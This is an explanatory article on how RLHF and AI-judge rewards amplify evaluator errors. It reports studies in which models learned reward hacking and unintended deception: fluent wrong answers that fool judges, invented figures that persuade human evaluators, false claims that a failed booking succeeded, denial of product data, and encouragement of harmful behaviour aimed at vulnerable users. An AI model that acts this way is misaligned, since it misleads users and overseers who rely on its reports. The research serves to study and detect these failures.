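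The trial with users wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had used as a reward. If users like being agreed with, both the reward and the trial will favour an agreeable model. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and several things changed at once, so it's unclear how much of the shift came from the clicks. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the quantitative results are good.

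### Correct answers that lose

When evaluators reward the wrong answer for its style, they also mark down a correct one. In the experiment on misconceptions, the reward model ranked true but bare corrections below persuasive falsehoods 95% of the time.

An answer can also lose because the evaluator can't follow it. The editor who found one of OpenAI's October manuscripts unintelligible would have thrown it away whether or not its proof was right. But Hosking and colleagues found that outputs written in complex language received slightly higher quality ratings. Technical vocabulary may impress readers as long as they feel they can follow the argument.

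Evaluators penalize honest uncertainty more consistently. Cautious outputs received the lowest quality ratings of all the styles Hosking and colleagues tested, although the researchers found fewer factual errors in them than in outputs without a tone instruction. The cautious outputs were also shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Some of the low ratings were surely deserved, since an accurate answer can be too vague to be useful.

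Penalising uncertainty can damage a model's calibration, which is the match between how confident it sounds and how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it calls 70% likely are correct. An evaluator comparing two answers can see that one sounds more confident, but cannot tell whether the model is calibrated, because that depends on how often it is right across many answers.

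Suppose a model gets equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and is right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. At first it hedges on 80% of the hard questions and none of the easy ones, so its unhedged answers are right 89% of the time. Now suppose that evaluators can't check the hard answers and reward unhedged ones one point more than hedged ones. With β at 0.5, training raises the share of hard questions answered without hedging from 20% to 65%, and unhedged answers are now right only 81% of the time. The model is as accurate as before, but its confidence is a weaker sign that an answer is right. Evaluators who could check the hard answers would prefer the hedged version when the answer was wrong, which would work against this shift.

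Hosking and colleagues report preliminary signs of such a drift. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality rating. The two models also differ in size and training data, so RLHF may not be the cause.

### When length and confidence are informative

Evaluators may have good reason to use these features, since a longer answer often covers more and people who know a subject tend to speak about it with confidence. The evidence partly supports this. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality ratings rose with length only until the outputs began to repeat themselves, and users of search chatbots cared less about length when they wanted a single fact. Both groups seem to have valued length for the content it added.

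A feature is evidence of correctness when it is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and 80% of correct answers are long, compared with 40% of wrong ones. An evaluator who knows only that an answer is long can conclude that it has a 67% chance of being correct. If training then teaches the policy to write long answers whether or not it knows the answer, 95% of correct and wrong answers alike may be long, and the chance falls to 50%.

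A confident tone is likewise useful evidence when it comes from knowledge. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, it came from a hidden instruction, and after preference training a model may sound confident partly because confidence was rewarded. Agreement is informative when the user is usually right, but the reward model is trained only on the fact that the agreeing answer won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that labels rewarding agreement with valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

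### Controlling for known biases

Developers can also use the formula for measuring a bias to remove it. They fit the formula to evaluators' choices with a term for length, then leave that term out when they score models or outputs. In the hard-task example, someone who knew the weight of polish could remove it the same way.

Correcting for length this way can remove too much. If longer answers win partly because they are more complete, the correction also removes some of the credit for completeness. The right correction also depends on the type of question. On factual questions, users gave length a weight of only 0.156, compared with 0.334 overall. If the two weights are on the same scale, subtracting the overall weight from votes on factual questions would make a mild preference for long answers look like a preference for short ones.

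Correcting some biases takes much more than a word count. Controlling for the number of citations penalises good and bad sources alike, and telling them apart requires reading the cited pages. For sycophancy, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false claims. The change subtracts a fixed penalty, 0.4 points in the simple example above, whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The paper doesn't test this version of the penalty. To use it, developers would need a reliable detector of agreement and would have to know which claims are false, which their evaluators did not know.

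Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction. They added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it, which made the answers it selected less sycophantic. But on the misconceptions, this version still did much worse than an ideal reward model that always ranked truthful answers highest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest changing the data instead, by recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the examples so that they don't favor agreement where the user needs correcting.

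These corrections all target known biases. A reward model corrected for length and irrelevant citations can still favour a confident tone. Developers can look for unknown biases by comparing evaluators' choices with gold labels and examining what the wrongly chosen answers have in common. Where nobody can supply gold labels, developers have to assume that the same features mislead evaluators as on tasks that have them.

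## How training amplifies the evaluators' errors

If 60% of evaluators prefer a wrong answer, the trained model will usually give that answer much more than 60% of the time. Training optimizes the policy for reward, so the policy learns to produce the higher-scoring answer as often as the KL penalty allows. The same mechanism makes RLHF work when evaluators are right.

### A 60:40 preference and a 55-fold shift

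In the hard-task example, the wrong polished answer scores 0.5 and the correct plain one 0.1, which matches the evaluators' 60:40 preference. The optimal policy is proportional to the starting model times exp(r/β), so the 0.4-point lead multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.4/β). With β at 0.1, this is exp(4), or about 55. If the starting model gave only these two answers, with the wrong one 10% of the time, the trained policy would give the wrong one 86% of the time. If the starting rate were 1%, the trained rate would be 36%.

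Training multiplies the policy's odds by the evaluators' own odds, about 1.5 to 1, raised to the power 1/β. Any β below 1 therefore amplifies the evaluators' preference. At β = 1 the policy's odds change by a factor of 1.5, and at β = 0.1 they change by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

Training amplifies correct preferences in the same way. On the easy task, 82% of evaluators chose the correct answer, and its reward was 1.5 points higher than the wrong answer's. Training with β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 3.3 million. RLHF can therefore produce a policy more reliable than the people who labelled its data. Developers who raise β to limit the damage on hard tasks give up some of this gain on easy ones.

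The exponential formula for the optimal policy is much older than RLHF. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it. The amplification comes from the objective, whichever algorithm developers use to optimize it. Real training runs stop before they reach the optimum, though, so the factor of 55 describes the optimum rather than the result of a given run.

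Deployed models provide only indirect evidence of this effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that earlier studies of growing sycophancy were mostly observational, and often couldn't separate the reward's effect from the training algorithm's. Controlled experiments need a reward that researchers can measure independently of the one they train on.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced human evaluators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, because asking people to rate outputs throughout training would have cost too much. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output that this "gold" model scored higher as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels.

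In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a policy against each of several small reward models and checked the results with a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human evaluators. The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n involves no training, but it still produces a new distribution of outputs, and its KL divergence from the starting model has an exact formula:

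KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula above comes from ranking all possible outputs from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). A single sample is equally likely to land at any rank u, while the best of n lands there with density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density. It is 0.19 for the best of 2, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 therefore less than doubles the KL divergence from the starting model.

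With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain over the starting model followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a describes the early improvement, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, the gain would be gone at about n = 5 million. The gain under reinforcement learning lasts until the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to existing data. The reinforcement learning curve can't hold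 very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but over-optimised by about the same amount.

Policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

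Random noise in the reward model's score can't explain the fall. Suppose the score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing high-scoring outputs then selects equally for quality and noise, so the gold score rises half as fast as the reward model's score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

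DPO and similar methods also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### What fresh labels can repair

A reward score can depart from true quality at two points. The reward model can mispredict the evaluators, and the evaluators can misjudge the output:

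score − true quality = (score − evaluators' valuation) + (evaluators' valuation − true quality)

Gao and colleagues measured only the first difference. Their gold model stands in for the evaluators, so its score is correct by definition, even for an output that would have fooled a person. They call this the main limitation of their work and mention the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

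When the policy starts producing unfamiliar outputs, developers can reduce the reward model's error by asking evaluators to compare those outputs and training a new reward model on the answers. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. They didn't test the estimate's assumptions that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

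More labels in a single round also help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the evaluator and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found the highest gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under the simplest version of this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

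The pattern also held in runs where noise had reversed 33.6% of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser. The Bradley-Terry formula generated these errors at random, most often between outputs of similar quality.

Collecting new labels doesn't fix the errors of evaluators who are fooled by polish. In the next round, 60% of evaluators again choose the polished but wrong answer, and the new reward model again scores it 0.4 points higher.

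Evaluators' errors can produce the same rise and fall in quality even when the reward model predicts the evaluators' judgments perfectly. Suppose half of all prompts are like the easy task and half like the hard one, and the starting model gives the correct plain answer half the time on both. The table shows the optimal policy with this reward model as developers lower β.

| β | Easy prompts right | Hard prompts right | All prompts right | Evaluators' average score |
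|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 82% | 40% | 61% | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 31% | 63% | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 12% | 56% | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 1.25 |

Accuracy peaks at 63% and then falls almost to its starting level, while the evaluators' score rises throughout. Accuracy falls because answers to the easy prompts have no room left to improve, and answers to the hard ones keep getting worse.

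Developers can detect over-optimisation by having evaluators compare the latest outputs with earlier ones, but only if the reward model is at fault. Evaluators will then start to prefer the earlier outputs, and developers can stop training or collect new labels. If the evaluators' own judgements are at fault, they prefer the latest outputs at every stage, even as quality declines. Only gold labels on the hard prompts would show the decline, and the evaluators' approval gives developers no reason to look for it.

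### When a KL penalty fails to help

The penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward's errors are small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus an error, and finds that whether the penalty works depends on how common extremely large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

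When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous reward while staying almost identical to the starting model. Suppose the chance that the reward overrates an output by more than t points is 1/t³. If the policy learns to produce outputs overrated by more than 1,000 points 1% of the time, its average reward rises by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If instead one output in 100,000 is overrated by more than a million points, the average reward still rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The policy's other outputs are unchanged, so its true quality hardly changes.

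If the chance of an error above t were exp(−t), either of these policies would have a KL divergence of about 10. The extreme outputs would be so improbable before training that making them likely would incur a large penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. To see whether tails are light in practice, they tested two openly available reward models. The scores of 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of over 13 and raised the average score by about 0.03 points.

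These tests make the extreme failure look unlikely for such reward models, although a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible strings. Even with heavy tails, the harmful policies are only one way to earn a high reward, and training may not find them. Developers can also prevent this failure by capping the reward.

But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall anyway. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true quality aren't independent. The hard task shows how quality can fall even when errors are small. Evaluators misjudge the gap between the two answers by 1.9 points, which is not a heavy-tailed error, but it always favours the wrong answer. The KL penalty measures only distance from the starting model, so it penalises a move towards a wrong answer as much as an equally large move towards a right one.

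### Policies trained against frozen judges

In RLHF experiments with people, evaluators' errors are hard to separate from the reward model's errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, removed the reward model by having an AI judge supply the reward directly. The task was to solve school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset, which includes the correct answers.

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first on 2,000 worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning on 5,473 other problems for 150 to 250 steps. For each attempt, a judge model received the problem and the solution, but not the answer key, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no". Training did not update the judges and used no KL penalty. Wang tested 12 pairings of the two policies with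 eight judges, which came from four model families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

When the smaller policy was paired with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge's acceptance rate on 200 held-out problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91 by step 150, while accuracy on those problems fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent but wrong solutions.

The next table gives results for the smaller policy with five of its judges. The policy's accuracy before training was 0.33 in every case. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers, and measured the later false positive rate on practice attempts in steps 101–150.

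| Judge | Answers accepted | Accuracy at step 150 | False positive rate | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 5.0 → 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 2.8 → 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 3.0 → 1.2 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 3.0 → 1.1 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 1.9 → 1.0 |

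The last column shows the factor by which an acceptance raises the odds that an answer is right. It is the share of right answers that the judge accepts divided by the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, this ratio is initially 0.80/0.265, or about 3, so an acceptance is fairly good evidence that an answer is right. After training, the ratio is at most 1/0.86, or about 1.2, even if the judge accepts every right answer, so an acceptance provides almost no evidence.

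The held-out results show the same pattern. Before training, accuracy was 0.33 and the judge's acceptance rate was 0.57, so at most 58% of accepted answers could have been right. After training, the limit was 27%. The judge had not changed, and its accuracy on the original answers would have been the same, so a developer who tested it only at the start would have missed the decline.

Accuracy during training could also have misled a developer, because it rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. In four of the pairings, Wang traced the rise to policies giving their most likely answer more consistently, which raised their average accuracy without teaching them to solve more problems. With the same 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 0.13 in the first 50 steps, while the accuracy of its most likely answers barely changed. The average gain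 in the accuracy of most likely answers never exceeded 0.04 in any pairing.

To check whether the policies were too small to learn from this amount of training, Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward and tested both policies on 500 held-out problems. The larger policy improved by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were responsible for its earlier lack of progress. The smaller one improved by 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges can't be blamed on them. The judges can still be blamed for its losses, since it ended at 0.32 with the answer key and at 0.25 or lower with five of its seven judges.

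*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found the same pattern when Qwen3 models trained on their own judgements of GSM8K answers, with their reasoning suppressed. The pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at 0.20. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors, so judges from different developers share many weaknesses.

### Judge quality and the capability gap

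Wang mainly asked what determines how badly a judge is fooled. Two possibilities are the judge's own skill and the capability gap, which is how far the judge is ahead of or behind the policy.

Wang measured each judge's skill before training by how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and the judges ranged from 68% to 89% across the pairings. More skilled judges were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges were also fooled less than smaller ones from the same family, but size was a poor predictor across families. Of the wrong answers each judge would originally have rejected, training led the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge to accept 37%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge 67% and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge 85%.

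Wang tested the capability-gap explanation by comparing pairings for which the two explanations predict different results. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. If the gap determined how long a judge lasts, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, its policy took about 26 steps to fool the judge on half of the wrong answers it would have rejected, compared with about 90 steps for the other pairing. A second comparison gave the same result.

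This favours the judge-quality explanation, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, especially as they share judges and policies. Each pairing had only two to four runs. The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the case that matters most for supervising very capable models. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved nearly as many problems as the policy did (58.5% compared with 61%).

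All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the judges answered without reasoning first. A KL penalty would probably have slowed the decline. But larger models can decline in the same way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a policy comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash trained against a weaker frozen judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy and the judge's reliability fell.

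## Whether models learn to convince evaluators instead of being right

The policies in Wang's experiments learned to fool AI judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of whether RLHF also teaches models to fool people, and found that it does. According to a later critique, much of the effect came from text missing from their training setup.

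### The experiment with human evaluators

If the reward used in training shares the evaluators' weaknesses, a policy that exploits the reward may also mislead the evaluators. Wen and colleagues call this "U-sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", because researchers in earlier studies had prompted or trained models to mislead on purpose.

The study used two tasks with gold labels. The first was QuALITY, a reading test with texts of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model was given only two of the original four options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and had to pick one and argue for it. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test (a small automatic check) for the problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

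On the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two policies, each against a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study of debate, and the general one on votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest unit tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

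The models trained were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are small and old by current standards. After training, 35 people hired on the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to reading questions. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the text. Ten computer science and engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who did badly in a practice phase, including some who just agreed with the model.

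### What the evaluators accepted

The table shows what changed with RLHF. Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs.

| Training reward | Approval by evaluators | Wrong verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

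The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training, so majority voting wouldn't have helped. On the reading task, evaluators also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence.

Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific run, 76% in the general run and 90% in the programming run, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for the other two), as expected with ten evaluators. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result either.

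Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had misled them. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when arguing for wrong answers. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it made up was more plausible. In one answer about open-access publishing, the model invented figures for the benefit to national economies, and the evaluator cited those figures as the reason for agreeing.

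The original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught the error only in the original model's program.

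As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the gold labels directly and had people judge 160 of the outputs. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger increase. On the reading task, though, training did not reward the control model for improving its arguments, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Its errors may have been less convincing because its arguments were poor.

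### A probe that missed the effect

If people can't spot a misleading output, developers might instead use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier probe detected flawed code from "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write such code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It ranked flawed code as more suspicious than sound code 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

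Wen and colleagues replaced the probe's simple classifier with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. The new probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model. This may be because a sleeper agent switches between two kinds of behaviour, which leaves a detectable trace, while a model trained with RLHF may write correct and incorrect programs in the same way. Whatever the reason, a detector's success on models deliberately built to deceive is weak evidence that it will catch a model that learned through RLHF to convince evaluators instead of being right.

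### What the models could read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the experiment after trying to build on its code. They had noticed that each trained reading policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, the model that Wen and colleagues released answered B to 88.5% of questions.

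Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing text. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's answer and argument, but not the story. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of the story, less than a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether these shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that they didn't for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

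A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would therefore be right only about 56% of the time, so correctness had little room to improve under any reward. Some improvement was possible, because the control trained on gold labels did become more accurate, assuming it read the same shortened stories.

Because the reward model doesn't see the story, it has no basis for scoring the correct option higher when both options have equally well-written arguments, unless the wording gives the answer away. A policy can still raise its score by writing a more persuasive argument, for instance by inventing quotations that nothing in the reward model's input contradicts.

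The paper's text doesn't discuss either omission, although an appendix table lists the inputs with no story among them. Chandna and colleagues consider both omissions major bugs. If they are right, the experiment would be closer to the deliberate kind that Wen and colleagues had set out to avoid.

To test this, they repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original setup, the reward again rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, which meant switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering, and in the new prompts they marked which quotations matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose to about 70%, from a starting level they give as 36% in one place and 49% in another. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%.

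Chandna and colleagues had introduced the new model, the new prompts and the full story together, so they ran a third version that kept the new model and prompts but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that most of the improvement came from the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the reward model still couldn't check anything. Either the newer model or the new prompts had prevented the original decline, and the researchers didn't test which.

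Chandna and colleagues also count a run as reward hacking only if the reward rises while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed flat, and the third version might still show that. Only human evaluators could tell whether it does, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

The same gap affects their most encouraging result, because a policy can become both more accurate and more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 70% while the false positive rate rises as it did in the original general run, from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of outputs that are wrong and accepted would fall only from 23% to 21%. Users would get many more correct answers but have more trouble catching the remaining errors.

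Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, partly because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. The task-specific reward model had also never received the story, so the same objection applies. The programming experiment is less vulnerable. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the best remaining evidence from the original study, even though it rests on ten evaluators and on a handwritten reward rather than one learned from comparisons.

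### Bug or realistic flaw?

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were intentional. They describe their models as model organisms, meaning models that researchers give a problem in order to study it. They still call the deception of human evaluators unintended, because they never prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the models to deceive people. They withheld the story to imitate people who can't check a long text in the time they have. They add that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

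The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing, because an evaluator with three minutes can search the text for a quotation, which is impossible for a reward model without the text. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model hadn't been able to read the whole story, but even they had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The reward model had less information than the evaluators it was supposed to represent, which makes this setup a poor example of the "standard RLHF pipeline" that the paper says it studied.

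Still, some real feedback is just as uninformed. A user who rates an answer without opening the web pages behind it hasn't seen the source text, just as the reward model hadn't seen the story.

The two sides disagree about how typical the setup was, but their results are consistent. Training favours whatever makes an answer convincing when the source of the reward can't check it, but being right becomes the easier way to score well when that source has the text. Most evaluators are in between, with some of the relevant information but too little time or expertise to use all of it.

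### When the model knows more than the user

The reading policies usually couldn't know the right answer. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the model has information the user lacks. In their simulated shop, an assistant can look up product features, while the customer sees only prices. They took Llama models that an earlier project had trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction and compared them with the versions before RLHF.

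In the three variants of each scenario, the assistant's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or did not show whether it had the feature. The table gives the share of answers in which the Llama 3 model claimed that the product had the feature.

| Assistant's data | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
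| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, more than 80% of the answers received the top satisfaction rating. During the same training, the assistant went from rarely denying its own data to denying it in most cases.

Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the facts or had stopped reporting them. They estimated its belief from the probability it gave to each answer when asked about the feature as a multiple-choice question. They then calculated

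index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs exactly, or if they always state the opposite, as a perfect liar's would. It approaches 1 when claims have nothing to do with beliefs, which is how the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit. After RLHF, the index was 0.285 higher. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still represented the facts reasonably well but had become less committed to reporting them.

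The probability of a multiple-choice answer is a rough measure of belief, but the shop results don't depend on it, because the researchers controlled what was in the data. Their evidence on subtler kinds of misleading language is weaker. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and technically true but misleading statements each became roughly 8–10% more frequent. An AI model labelled these, and people given the same task agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance.

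### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the model themselves. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, then trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The study used four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Carroll is also an author of the critique, which accepts that training on users' feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

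In the booking setting, the tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather.

Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped giving false confirmations but steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice. In the therapy setting, mixing in standard safety data didn't help much, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data.

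A model can learn to target vulnerable users even when they are rare. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the conversation included hints about each user's character. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved well with the rest. If, for example, ordinary users rate a responsible answer +1 and a harmful one −1, and vulnerable users do the reverse, then responsible answers for everyone would earn 0.96 on average, harmful answers for everyone would earn −0.96, and giving each group what it rewards would earn 1. Training favours the last option, but a developer watching average ratings would see an improvement of only 0.04. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the harmful behaviour either.

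Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead of real ones, partly for ethical reasons, and chose which of them would reward harmful answers. The study therefore shows how training on such feedback changes a model, but not how many real people give it. The researchers expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

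### Answers that convince AI judges

Wang takes the phrase "more convincing, not more correct" from Zhou, who trained models on their own verdicts. When the same model writes and judges the answers, the pass rate can rise just because the judge has become more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by keeping a copy of the original judge and showing it wrong answers from before and after training. The copy's false positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the errors had become more convincing.

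Zhou also trained a model with the answer key as the reward and left everything else the same. Accuracy rose by three points and the judge's overestimate didn't grow, so using the judge as the reward had caused the earlier growth.

How far acceptance can exceed accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong:

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

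The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. With reasoning suppressed and accuracy near 20%, the gap reached 74 points. When the 4-billion-parameter model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only about 9 points. The largest gaps thus come from tasks the policy mostly fails. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the effect appeared in only three of five runs.

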